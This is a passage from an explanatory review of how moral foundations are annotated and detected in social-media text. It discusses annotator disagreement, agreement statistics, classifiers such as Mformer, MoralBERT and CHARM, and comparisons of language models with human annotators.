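At least three annotators labelled each tweet, and a majority vote decided which labels it received. Hoover and colleagues counted half the votes as a majority, so two annotators out of four were enough. This matters most for the election tweets, most of which had four annotators. Even-sized groups decided 2,979 moral labels there, and 61 percent of those labels had the support of exactly half the group. Requiring more than half the votes would remove that 61 percent. Accepting half the votes can also give a tweet contradictory labels, because if two annotators choose Purity and two choose "non-moral", the tweet receives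 both.

All the annotators were undergraduates at the University of Southern California. The article describes 13 of them. Ten called themselves at least slightly liberal and two at least slightly conservative. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the 13 averaged 3.67 out of 5 for Care and 1.46 for Purity, while politically moderate Americans average about 3.4 and 2.1. Ren and colleagues count 23 annotators in the data, so the article's figures may not cover all of them.

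### One tweet, four annotators

One post in the guide reads, "Everything that is going on with abortion these days is reprehensible." The word "reprehensible" makes it a moral statement, but nothing in the post indicates a foundation. A secular liberal would probably be complaining that women are losing their rights, which falls under Fairness, while a conservative Christian would more likely be objecting to abortion itself, for which the guide suggests Purity.

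Suppose three annotators label the post. Ana thinks of women's rights and chooses the vice of Fairness. Ben thinks of the sanctity of life and chooses the vice of Purity. Carla thinks of someone getting hurt, whether a woman or an unborn child, and chooses the vice of Care. Each label gets a third of the votes, so none passes. "Non-moral" doesn't pass either, so the post gets no label even though all three annotators consider it moral.

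If a fourth annotator, Dev, agrees with Ben, Purity gets two of the four votes and becomes the official label, but if he agrees with Ana, the official label is Fairness. A classifier would therefore learn a different label for the same post depending on which annotators the researchers happened to assign.

None of the four has made an obvious mistake. They can't check their guesses about the author, and the scheme has no label for a post that is clearly moral but belongs to no particular foundation. A later corpus of about 16,000 comments from 12 Reddit forums, built partly by people who had worked on the Twitter corpus, added the label "thin morality" for comments that condemn or praise something without giving a more specific reason. It also replaces Fairness with Equality and Proportionality, as the MFQ-2 does. At least three trained annotators labelled each comment.

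Because of these changes, labels from the two corpora don't correspond exactly. An annotator of the Twitter corpus who was unsure about the abortion post had to choose a foundation or label it non-moral. With the Reddit labels, the same person could record that the post made a moral judgement without choosing a foundation. A difference in how often Purity appears in the two corpora could therefore come from the available labels as well as from what people wrote.

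### Labelling Chinese posts

*The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* contains 25,671 posts on seven topics, including animal protection, house prices, the Hangzhou Asian Games and a film about the Chinese volunteer army. Three Chinese undergraduates labelled the posts with the same ten virtues and vices. The labelling guide closely follows the American one and keeps its abortion example, which involves a secular liberal and a conservative Christian.

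According to the corpus's makers, Chinese speakers often express feelings indirectly to preserve face and social harmony, and a sentence's meaning can depend heavily on tone and context. Weibo also moderates posts strictly, so people tend to be restrained or use innuendo about sensitive subjects. Annotators who look mainly for explicit signals, as the guide tells them to, will probably miss some criticism that Chinese readers would recognise at once. About 55 percent of the posts are labelled non-moral, but some of these may express moral views cautiously.

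Face has no label of its own, so an annotator who reads that a son has shamed his parents in front of the neighbours must label this as Loyalty, Authority or non-moral. Using the same labels in both countries makes the two corpora easier to compare, but annotators of the Chinese corpus can then record only the kinds of morality that the theory already lists.

The Weibo annotators also handled disagreement differently, discussing disputed posts until they reached a consensus and keeping only the most significant label when a post had several. The final counts for the five foundations and "non-moral" add up to 25,671, the number of posts. A post about volunteers who rescue animals out of patriotic duty could count towards both Care and Loyalty in the Twitter corpus, but would count towards only one of them in the Weibo corpus.

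### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of texts to which two annotators give the same label. Like accuracy, it is misleading when most texts are non-moral. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 posts and each marks 5 as moral, but only one post is marked by both. They agree on that post and on the 91 that neither marked, so their raw agreement is 92 percent, even though they agree on only one of the nine posts that at least one of them marked as moral.

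Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each annotator labeled 5 of the 100 posts "moral" at random, both would say "moral" 0.05 × 0.05 of the time and both would say "non-moral" 0.95 × 0.95 of the time. Adding these gives a chance agreement of 0.905. The observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.16, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

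Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when a label is rare, because a few disputed posts can pull it down. They also report PABAK, a version adjusted for how common the label is. With two possible answers, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus 1, or 0.84 in this example. But it would also be 0.84 if the annotators had each marked four posts with none in common, so it can't show whether people recognise a rare foundation.

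Hoover and colleagues report both measures, using a form of kappa for more than two annotators. The table gives their results for the virtue of each foundation in two of the seven topics.

| Virtue of | Black Lives Matter, kappa | Black Lives Matter, PABAK | Hate speech, kappa | Hate speech, PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Fairness | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
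| Loyalty | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Authority | 0.54 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.57 |
| Purity | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Agreement on Fairness in the hate-speech tweets looks excellent by PABAK but almost random by kappa. Only 10 of those tweets received the label by majority vote, so the high PABAK mostly reflects agreement that the label didn't apply. The odd figures for Authority are about what one would expect if one of three annotators had applied the label to roughly a third of the tweets and the other two had hardly ever used it. Majority voting would hide this, since the two would nearly always outvote the one.

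In the Weibo corpus, kappa ranges from 0.45 for posts about people's livelihoods to 0.92 for posts about protecting animals. Most of the values are higher than those for the tweets, but that doesn't prove that Chinese posts are easier to label. The students settled their disagreements by discussion, and if they calculated kappa afterwards, it partly reflects agreement that the discussion produced.

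Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to the Cronbach's alpha used for questionnaires, can be calculated even when different annotators have labelled different texts. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so, as with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ren and colleagues used it for the Twitter corpus, where some annotators labelled no tweets in common. Agreement was low to moderate for all five foundations, and clearly lower for Loyalty, Authority and Purity than for Care and Fairness.

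### Error or a real difference

Some disagreement is error, as when annotators get tired, miss a joke or click the wrong box. These errors should be more or less random, whereas an annotator who sees morality differently should consistently differ from the others in the same direction. But consistent disagreement isn't enough to show a moral difference, because the annotator may instead have understood the task differently.

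For the German project *The Moralization Corpus*, Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) collected 11,503 short passages from sources such as parliamentary debates, letters to the editor and court reports. Their annotators looked for moralising, defined as using a moral value to support a demand. A letter that cites child poverty to insist that politicians be held to account counts as moralising, but a description of a research project on child poverty does not.

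Becker and colleagues then gave 150 passages and the same detailed instructions to two student assistants with a few months' experience and three experts who had worked on the project for more than a year. The students marked 23 and 24 percent of the passages as moralising, and the experts marked 38 percent on average. Language models given the same instructions marked 59 percent. Becker and colleagues attribute the gap between students and experts to the experts' familiarity with the project's definition, which is broader than the everyday idea of moralising and includes demands that the writer only implies.

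This explanation also fits the labels in the finished corpus, where 73 of the 150 passages (49 percent) count as moralising, more than even the experts found on this occasion. Three experts had earlier rechecked the test passages that the first annotators had marked as neutral and found 278 more cases of moralising. People who look again for implied demands evidently find more of them. However, with only two students and three experts, differences between individuals could explain some of the gap.

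The experts also agreed with one another more than the students did, but they had spent longer applying the same definition, and one of them led the project. Their agreement shows that people can learn to apply the definition consistently, not that the experts were right. The students may be the better guide to whether the definition matches what ordinary readers would call moralising.

Differences in background can matter too, though the best evidence comes from tasks other than labelling foundations. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people to rate how harmful they found AI-generated images, from 0 to 4. The average rating was 0.98 among women and 0.77 among men, and 1.09 among Black participants and 0.70 among White participants. Many of the images sexualised women, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference between men and women, which hardly changed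 when Wang and colleagues left out the 350 image pairs that were sexual or about gender.

Participants also raised moral considerations unprompted. Wang and colleagues used a language model to look for moral foundations, and it found them in 24 percent of participants' comments but not in the instructions. Agreement was slightly lower for images whose comments expressed Care or Purity. Only about one rating in six came with a comment, so the comments may overrepresent people with strong feelings.

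Annotators' moral values seem to affect their labels in *D3CODE*. Comparing each annotator's MFQ scores with the labels they chose would test whether the same is true of the Twitter corpus. Hoover and colleagues collected the scores for this purpose but had not yet made full use of them, and Ren and colleagues could not get access to them. It is therefore still unclear whether annotators who care little about Purity overlook it or notice it more because they find it strange.

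### Predicting each annotator's labels

Ren and colleagues trained a program to predict how each of the 23 annotators would label a tweet, instead of taking a vote. They started from BERT, a language model that converts a text into a list of 768 numbers. For each foundation, an ordinary classifier turns this list into three scores, for virtue, vice and absent, and picks the highest. It predicts the same label for every annotator, so if two people see Purity in a tweet and two don't, it will be wrong about at least two of them.

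Their simpler model adds three adjustments for each annotator, learned from the labels that person gave to other tweets. It then converts the adjusted scores into probabilities:

probability of a label = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over the three labels

Suppose a model gives a tweet scores of 1.0 for the virtue of Purity, 0 for the vice and 1.5 for absent. Without any adjustment, the probabilities are 0.33, 0.12 and 0.55, so the model predicts that Purity is absent. For an annotator who applies the Purity label readily, the adjustments might be +0.5, 0 and −0.5. The scores become 1.5, 0 and 1.0, which raises the probability of the virtue to 0.55, so the model predicts the virtue instead.

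A larger model gives each annotator a separate set of 771 numbers, so it can also learn that an annotator reacts differently to particular kinds of tweet. The table shows each model's F1 score for predicting individual labels on unseen tweets, averaged over virtue, vice and absent.

| Foundation | Same answer for everyone | Three adjustments per annotator | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
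| Fairness | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Loyalty | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Authority | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Purity | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

Knowing who the annotator was would not help if the disagreements were only random errors. Ren and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement reflects individual perspectives, and they note that the binding foundations gain the most from this information. In these figures, Authority and Purity do gain the most, but Loyalty gains hardly more than Care.

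It is less certain that the perspectives are moral. When Ren and colleagues replaced the learned adjustments with a simple record of how often each annotator used each label, the smaller model did about as well. Much of its improvement may therefore come from some annotators applying a label more readily than others. Annotators also worked on different sets of tweets, so the model could use an annotator's identity partly as a clue to a tweet's topic.

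Four annotators who had seen similar tweets provide a better comparison. Two of them tended to mark both Care and Fairness as absent. The other two both leaned towards the vice of Care, but on Fairness one favoured "absent" and the other the virtue. A general readiness to use moral labels can't explain why these two agreed on Care but not on Fairness. They might have different ideas of what is fair, or have understood the instructions for Fairness differently.

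Most researchers want one label per text, but a model of individual annotators predicts one for each person. Ren and colleagues therefore also averaged the predicted labels of all 23 annotators for each tweet. Compared with the majority labels, the simpler model did about as well as an ordinary classifier, but the larger one did substantially worse. It had to predict how people would label topics they had never worked on. It also needs some of a new reader's labels before it can represent that person.

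### What a detector learns from majority labels

A classifier trained on majority labels learns to predict how most of a particular group of annotators would label a text. For the Twitter corpus, those annotators were students at one Californian university, most of them apparently liberal. A perfect score on unseen tweets from the corpus would show only that the classifier's labels match those of the majority. If the annotators all miss a religious allusion, the same error by the classifier counts as correct.

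Labels can still be useful. Annotators agree fairly well on some foundations in some topics, such as Loyalty in the Black Lives Matter tweets, and a majority vote discards little information in those cases. Where annotators are split, researchers can keep the individual votes and report, for example, that half the annotators saw Purity. They can also recruit annotators with a wider range of politics and religion, though a majority vote would still discard the minority's labels.

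The problem is more serious when researchers use a detector to study the people who wrote the texts. Suppose the author of the abortion post is a conservative Christian and the annotators mostly read such posts as Ana did. The detector will label the post Fairness, and a researcher who adds up its labels will conclude that the author cares about women's reproductive rights. More posts of the same kind would only make the researcher more confident in that conclusion.

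## Training software to recognise moral foundations

Researchers can train a program to recognise moral foundations by giving it thousands of labelled texts, instead of compiling a dictionary of moral words by hand. These classifiers match human labels much better than dictionaries do, at least on texts like the ones they learned from. Large language models can attempt the task without labelled examples, but researchers disagree about how well they do it.

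### From a post to a label

Most of these classifiers start from a pretrained language model, a program trained to predict missing words in a large amount of text. This teaches it, for example, that "fired" means one thing near "boss" and another near "gun". Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of labelled texts.

Mformer, the classifier by Nguyen and colleagues, is built on the language model RoBERTa. Given the post "Twenty years at that plant and they fired him by text message," it splits the text into words and pieces of words and puts a marker in front. RoBERTa turns the marker and each piece into 768 numbers, then passes them through 12 layers, which repeatedly adjust each piece's numbers based on the others. After the last layer, the marker's numbers summarise the whole post. A small added component converts this summary into two scores, one for "present" and one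 for "absent". The scores are then converted into a probability with the same formula that Ren and colleagues' model of individual annotators uses.

Mformer has a separate copy of the model for each foundation. With invented scores, the post might come out like this:

| Foundation | Present score | Absent score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Fairness | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.77 |
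| Loyalty | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.27 |
| Authority | −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Purity | −1.7 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

During training, the program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human label. If the annotators chose Fairness, the penalty is −ln(0.77), or 0.26. If they chose Purity, it is −ln(0.05), or 3.0, and the program changes the model's internal numbers much more. After many thousands of these corrections, the probabilities come closer to the annotators' choices.

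Researchers also need a threshold to turn scores into labels. With a threshold of 0.5, the post is labelled only with Fairness, while a threshold of 0.25 adds Care and Loyalty. The threshold affects F1 but not AUROC, which depends only on how the classifier ranks texts. In one of their studies of Reddit, Nguyen and colleagues counted the top-scoring fifth of posts as expressing each foundation. This works for comparing posts with one another, but it would find Purity in 20 percent of any collection, even if none of the posts expressed it.

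Finally, researchers test the classifier on labelled texts that they kept out of training. These usually come from the same collections as the training texts, so a test tweet about the Baltimore protests resembles thousands of tweets in the training data. A harder test uses texts from a new domain, meaning a platform, topic or kind of writing that was not in the training data.

### Mformer and MoralBERT

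Mformer dates from 2023 and was trained on 87,135 texts: the tweets of the Twitter corpus, 34,262 sentences from the news articles behind the eMFD dictionary, and 17,886 Reddit comments. Nguyen and colleagues counted a foundation as present if at least one annotator chose it, and kept a tenth of the texts for testing. They also tried a single model that predicted all five foundations, but its AUROC was 11 to 19 percent lower.

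| Test texts | Mformer's AUROC, lowest to highest foundation |
|---|---|
| Held-out texts from all three sources | 0.83–0.85 |
| Held-out news sentences only | 0.71–0.75 |
| 320 arguments from debate websites | 0.81–0.86 |
| 115 short scenes by psychologists, each violating a foundation | 0.75–0.95 |
| About 29,000 everyday rules of conduct | 0.70–0.80 |
| About 11,000 rules implied by chatbots' answers | 0.65–0.75 |

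Mformer did better on the debate arguments, which were new to it, than on news sentences from articles like those in its training data. Label quality probably explains much of this difference. The news annotators had highlighted passages in whole articles, and Nguyen and colleagues later split the articles into sentences and treated every unhighlighted sentence as lacking the foundation. The labels for the everyday rules are also noisy. One rule is that people should temper honesty with compassion, and Mformer's high Care score for it counts as an error because the annotators had not chosen Care.

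Other errors came from the classifier, which tended to mistake Loyalty for Authority in the psychologists' scenes, such as one where a head cheerleader boos her own school's team. It also gave a Purity score of 0.99 to a comment that called wage slavery "disgusting" and urged a comrade to organise, although people often use the language of disgust to condemn exploitation.

Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024), in *MoralBERT*, trained a separate classifier for each virtue and vice, using 20,628 tweets, 13,995 Reddit posts and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination. They required half the annotators to agree on a label. The Reddit annotators had not distinguished virtues from vices, so the researchers made the distinction using software that rates how positive or negative a text is. This is a rough substitute because an angry post can still defend a virtue.

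The table compares F1 scores for the best version of MoralBERT and for GPT-4, which received only a prompt describing the foundations. MoralBERT was trained on other posts from all three platforms for the first test, and only on posts from Twitter and Reddit for the second.

| Label | All platforms, MoralBERT | All platforms, GPT-4 | Unseen Facebook, MoralBERT | Unseen Facebook, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
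| Care, virtue | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Care, vice | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Fairness, virtue | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Fairness, vice | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Loyalty, virtue | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Loyalty, vice | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Authority, virtue | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Authority, vice | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Purity, virtue | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
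| Purity, vice | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

MoralBERT lost its lead on the unfamiliar platform, so part of its advantage on familiar ones must have come from learning how people write on those platforms and how annotators labelled their posts. The Facebook scores for the Loyalty foundation are uncertain because annotators labelled only 40 posts as loyalty and 38 as betrayal.

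### Domain-adversarial training

A classifier trained on text from several platforms can use the platform as a clue. In Mformer's data, 31 percent of tweets but only 11 percent of Reddit comments express Loyalty. A classifier could make fewer errors by guessing "no Loyalty" when it recognised Reddit's style and abbreviations, but that shortcut would be useless on Facebook.

Domain-adversarial training tries to prevent this. Preniqi and colleagues added a second small classifier that guesses the platform from the same summary of the text that the moral classifier uses. The second classifier learns to guess as well as it can. Normally its errors would also teach the language model to make the platform easier to recognise, but a step called gradient reversal flips the sign of that correction. The language model is then, in effect, minimising

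moral classification error − λ × platform classification error

where λ sets how strongly it tries to hide the platform. If this works perfectly, the summary still helps to identify moral foundations but not where the text came from. Two further terms in the training stop the summary from drifting too far from what the pretrained model produced.

Average F1 rose only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.48 on familiar platforms and from 0.22 to 0.24 on the unseen Facebook posts. Hiding the platform removes a misleading clue, but it cannot teach a program how words it has already seen are used in a new debate.

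### Why classifiers fail on new topics

In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) introduced Tomea, a method for comparing what classifiers learn from different topics. They trained a classifier for each of the seven topics in the Twitter corpus. Tomea estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction by removing it from a tweet, alone and together with other words, and measuring how the prediction changes. Adding up these effects across tweets gives a list of influential words for each virtue and vice in each topic.

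"Looting" is the clearest example of a word whose moral foundation changes with the topic. It was associated with the vice of Care in the All Lives Matter tweets and with the vice of Fairness in the tweets about the 2016 election, plausibly because people in the first debate were talking about riots and people in the second about politicians enriching themselves. A classifier that learned the word from one topic would apply the wrong foundation in the other.

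Groups can also disagree about whether a theme is good or bad. Rebellion is the vice paired with the Authority foundation, and "mayhem" and "overthrow" were strong signs of it in the All Lives Matter tweets. In the Black Lives Matter tweets, strong signs included "defiance" and "encourage", apparently because many of those writers approved of resisting authority. Liscio and colleagues caution that such examples may not be significant on their own and could change with other data.

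The overall measure of difference between topics has better support. The more two topics differed in how much influence their shared words had, the worse a classifier from one did on the other, with a correlation of −0.79. The relationship did not hold for the Baltimore protests or hate speech, where few tweets have moral labels. The scores probably also overstate how well the classifiers transfer to a new topic, because each was trained on the other six topics first and then on its own.

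Topics also differ in how often each foundation occurs. Skórski (2026), in *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, reports that at least one annotator saw Purity in 53 percent of the #MeToo tweets but in 9 percent of those about the Baltimore protests. For Authority, the figures are 66 percent for #MeToo and 18 percent for the election. A classifier trained on #MeToo would predict both foundations far too often on other topics, and a threshold that suited one topic would work badly on another.

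Changing the language seems to harm classifier performance less, as long as the topic stays the same. For about 200 dollars, Skórski had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate roughly 50,000 of the labelled tweets and Reddit comments into Polish, then trained simple classifiers on each version. Their AUROC differed by only 0.01 to 0.02. But the Polish texts still had American authors, mostly American subjects and the original annotators' labels. A classifier trained on them could easily misclassify what Poles write about their own church or government.

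### CHARM

In 2026, *Less Is Moral* introduced CHARM, a classifier designed to work better on unfamiliar texts. It is built on Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, compared with 110 million in the model behind MoralBERT. Training leaves Llama's original parameters unchanged and adjusts only small additions amounting to 0.56 percent of the model.

CHARM trains in two stages. It first learns the five foundations from 30 percent of Mformer's training pool and from the tweets in *MFTCXplain*, which are in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese. The annotators of *MFTCXplain* also marked hate speech and highlighted the words that justified each moral label. The second stage uses only these tweets and adds three components. One predicts which words an annotator would highlight and gives them more weight in CHARM's summary of the text. Another adds scores from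 the dictionary for Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, such as how strongly the words suggest family duty or respect for property. The third estimates whether the text is hate speech and adjusts the summary accordingly.

The next table compares CHARM with Mformer and *MoVa*, a method that prompts the language model GPT-4o mini without further training. Each cell gives AUROC, then F1.

| Test texts | CHARM | Mformer | MoVa |
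|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter corpus | 0.87 / 0.72 | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.57 |
| Reddit comments | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.80 / 0.48 |
| News sentences | 0.83 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.37 |
| *MFTCXplain* tweets | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.52 |
| Debate arguments | 0.87 / 0.54 | 0.86 / 0.51 | 0.87 / 0.49 |
| Everyday rules | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.76 / 0.52 |
| Rules implied by chatbots | 0.73 / 0.50 | 0.70 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.51 |
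| Psychologists' scenes | 0.89 / 0.67 | 0.81 / 0.52 | 0.96 / 0.69 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | 0.82 / 0.38 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.78 / 0.36 |

CHARM was trained on texts from the first four sources and none from the last five. It beat Mformer on all five unseen sources, though the comparison on the Brazilian comments favoured CHARM, which had been trained on Portuguese tweets, while Mformer had been trained only on English texts. Its results against MoVa were mixed. On the psychologists' scenes, a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on moral labels also beat CHARM, with an AUROC of 0.92. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. When the 320 debate arguments were repeatedly divided into different training and test sets, CHARM's F1 typically varied by 0.08, more than its lead over either rival.

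The cooperation scores seem to help most. Without them, F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on the debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the psychologists' scenes. On the two collections of rules, removing them lowered F1 but raised AUROC by 0.02. The scores may have helped the program set a usable threshold there without improving how it ranked the texts.

CHARM transferred poorly when one source at a time was left out of its training. Its AUROC on the omitted source was 0.55 for the Twitter corpus, 0.55 for the Reddit comments and 0.52 for the news sentences, all close to guessing. Leaving out Reddit also cut its score on the psychologists' scenes from 0.89 to 0.53. This may be due as much to CHARM's design as to differences between platforms. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, a much smaller fine-tuned model called DeBERTa had an AUROC of 0.71–0.82 when trained on Twitter and tested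 on Reddit or the reverse, compared with 0.83–0.91 on texts from the platform it was trained on.

### Language models as annotators

A large language model can label a text directly if a researcher describes the foundations in a prompt. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick this way. They compared the models with nearly 700 human annotators, who had supplied more than 250,000 annotations of over 100,000 tweets, news passages and Reddit comments.

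The comparison takes no vote on the correct label. A Bayesian model assumes that each text either expresses a foundation or does not, and that each annotator has a certain chance of noticing the foundation when it is there and of seeing it when it is not. From the whole pattern of agreement, it estimates these chances together with the probability that each text expresses the foundation:

P(present) ∝ share of texts with the foundation × chance of each annotator's answer if it is present

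Suppose that 20 percent of posts express Purity, and that each of three annotators notices it in half of the posts that express it and wrongly sees it in 5 percent of those that don't. One annotator chooses Purity for a post and two do not. The probability that Purity is present and the annotators answer this way is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.025. The probability that it is absent and they answer this way is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.036. Given their answers, the probability that the post expresses Purity is therefore 0.025/0.061, or about 41 percent. A majority vote would have marked Purity as absent, while a rule that one annotator is enough would have marked it as present.

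By this standard, the language models missed 19 percent of the foundations present, while the average human missed 53 percent. The models wrongly marked a foundation in 16 percent of the texts without it, compared with 10 percent for humans. They usually ranked among the top quarter of annotators, though DeepSeek and Llama, for example, ranked below the middle for Fairness on Reddit. Another model, GPT-5 mini, ranked slightly below the middle for Loyalty, Authority and Purity in the news.

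A weakness of the method is that Skorski and Landowska counted each language model as one more annotator, so its answers helped determine the standard it was judged against. In the example above, suppose that a language model also chooses Purity, and that it is estimated to detect Purity in 90 percent of the texts that express it and to report it wrongly in 10 percent of those that don't. The probability of Purity then rises from 41 to 86 percent. Human annotators also influence the standard, but each labelled only some of the texts, while the language model labelled practically all of them. The method also assumes a single right answer and treats disagreement as error, although some of it may reflect real differences in moral perspective.

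An independent expert checked a selection of posts in which a language model had labelled much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the model in most cases. This supports the claim that people miss moral content, but posts selected this way could not show what the models missed. Some of the published examples are also debatable. Claude labelled a comment as Authority because it scolded someone for not reporting a stolen cat to the police, but calling the police is a practical step and weak evidence of respect for authority.

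### Why the studies disagree

A month earlier, the same two researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Moral Gap*. In that study, language models missed most instances of several foundations and did worse than the fine-tuned DeBERTa. Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the same collection of Reddit comments.

| Foundation | Missed, *The Moral Gap* | Missed, *Beyond Human Judgment* | False alarms, *The Moral Gap* | False alarms, *Beyond Human Judgment* |
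|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 32% | 5% | 19% | 15% |
| Fairness | 49% | 12% | 20% | 27% |
| Loyalty | 54% | 9% | 10% | 20% |
| Authority | 57% | 17% | 14% | 17% |
| Purity | 70% | 8% | 6% | 10% |

Much of the gap comes from the reference labels. *The Moral Gap* counts a foundation as present if any annotator chose it. If only one of three annotators sees Purity in a comment, a language model that agrees with the other two is marked wrong, as those two annotators would be. The Bayesian method usually gives such lone votes less weight, so the same answer often counts as correct.

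The labels cannot explain everything, however, because Claude also gave different answers in the two studies. The figures in *The Moral Gap* imply that it marked Loyalty as present in about 14 percent of the comments. In the later study it must have marked roughly 20 percent or more, since it marked 20 percent of the comments labelled as not containing Loyalty and nearly all the others. The most likely reason is the prompt. In the later study Claude had to answer true or false for each foundation, while *The Moral Gap* does not print its prompts.

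Other evidence shows that prompts affect a model's errors. When Skorski and Landowska changed the prompt in *The Moral Gap* to encourage more labels, the effect was much like lowering a threshold. Claude Sonnet 3.7 missed fewer cases of Loyalty on Reddit (26 percent, down from 58), but its false alarms rose from 9 to 35 percent and its F1 fell from 0.38 to 0.32. A prompt can also make some errors unavoidable. *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026) includes a prompt that requires the single most prominent foundation, so a model that follows it will miss at least one label in any text that has two.

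Thresholds also complicate the comparison with DeBERTa. *The Moral Gap* reports that DeBERTa missed 13 percent of Purity on Reddit, but also gives its recall as 57 percent, which would mean it missed 43 percent. The two figures apparently come from different thresholds, so comparing the 13 percent with Claude's 70 percent is misleading. The gap in F1 is smaller, with DeBERTa at 0.44 and Claude at 0.33. DeBERTa was also trained on labels made under the same lenient rule. When it was trained on Twitter instead, its average F1 on Reddit fell from 0.58 to 0.49, close to Claude's 0.46.

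The same answers can score well or badly depending on the metric. *Beyond Human Judgment* reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of present foundations that a model finds and the share of absent ones that it leaves out. Claude's balanced accuracy for Purity on Reddit was 91 percent. If 5 percent of the comments expressed Purity, only about a third of Claude's Purity labels would be correct, and its F1 would be 0.49. Preniqi and colleagues report two versions of F1 for MoralBERT. It averages 0.48 when they count only the moral labels and 0.73 when they also give credit for recognising texts without them.

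*MFTCXplain* is another study whose pessimistic results depend partly on the scoring. GPT-4o mini and a large Llama model recognised hate speech well, with F1 scores up to 0.84, but their scores for moral labels were mostly below 0.35 and never above 0.44. Each tweet in English, Italian and Persian had only one annotator, so a low score in those languages means disagreement with one person. The models also had to distinguish virtues from vices. *Less Is Moral* reports a higher F1 of 0.52 on tweets from the same collection for MoVa, which also uses GPT-4o mini. In that test, MoVa had to identify only the five foundations, and it used thresholds chosen to maximise F1.

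Prompted language models are probably better at this task than *The Moral Gap* suggests, but less clearly superior to people than *Beyond Human Judgment* concludes. Both comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer obvious mistakes. But better models would still leave it unclear whether a text expresses a foundation that only one annotator in three sees in it.

### The hardest foundations

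Care is usually among the easiest foundations to detect. It came first in the Bayesian comparison, with an average balanced accuracy of 85 percent, and tied for first with Fairness in Mformer's main test. It also held up best when DeBERTa was transferred between Twitter and Reddit. People often express Care in fairly direct words about suffering and help.

Loyalty and Purity are most often the hardest foundations to recognise. Mformer had its lowest AUROC on these two, though only by 0.02, and the language models in *The Moral Gap* missed them more than any other foundation on Twitter. MoralBERT's lowest F1 on familiar platforms was 0.25, for the vice of Purity. Purity may be difficult partly because its vocabulary is flexible. When Liscio and colleagues asked people to compare the influential words from different topics, the participants' judgements of similarity agreed well with Tomea's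 results for Fairness but not at all for the virtue of Purity.

The ranking varies, however. In the Bayesian comparison, Fairness had the lowest average accuracy, at 80 percent, and Purity came second only to Care. On Reddit, DeBERTa ranked texts better for Purity than for Fairness, with an AUROC of 0.86 compared with 0.83, but its F1 was lower for Purity (0.44) than for Fairness (0.64). Annotators had marked Purity in about 10 percent of the Reddit comments and Fairness in about 30 percent. When a foundation is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. A low F1 for Purity may therefore reflect only how rarely people wrote about it.

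## Why moral language is not the same as moral traits

Researchers often infer people's values from labelled texts by assuming that people who use more words related to a moral foundation care more about it. This works only if people voice the moral concerns they have, if their words depend more on their values than on their audience or the news, and if they endorse the values behind the moral words they use. For example, a woman who cares deeply about loyalty may never write about it because nobody has let her down, while a man who cares less about it may mention it every day because he runs a football club's fan page.

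### How rarely people talk about morality

People seem to talk about morality much less than they think. *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* reports a survey of 581 Americans on how much of their daily conversation involved morality. Their estimates averaged 21.5 percent across four versions of the question. In one version, which listed 15 topics, morality got 17.9 percent, not far behind food at 22.7 percent.

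The team then analysed recordings of 542 other Americans, made by a phone app that automatically recorded a few moments of sound several times an hour. Trained annotators read all 50,961 transcripts and found one of the five foundations in only 3.9 percent. Counting general moral words such as "wrong" and "good" raised the figure to 4.7 percent. The annotators do not seem to have been strict, since they labelled "Ew. That looks disgusting" as Purity and "I love you" as Care.

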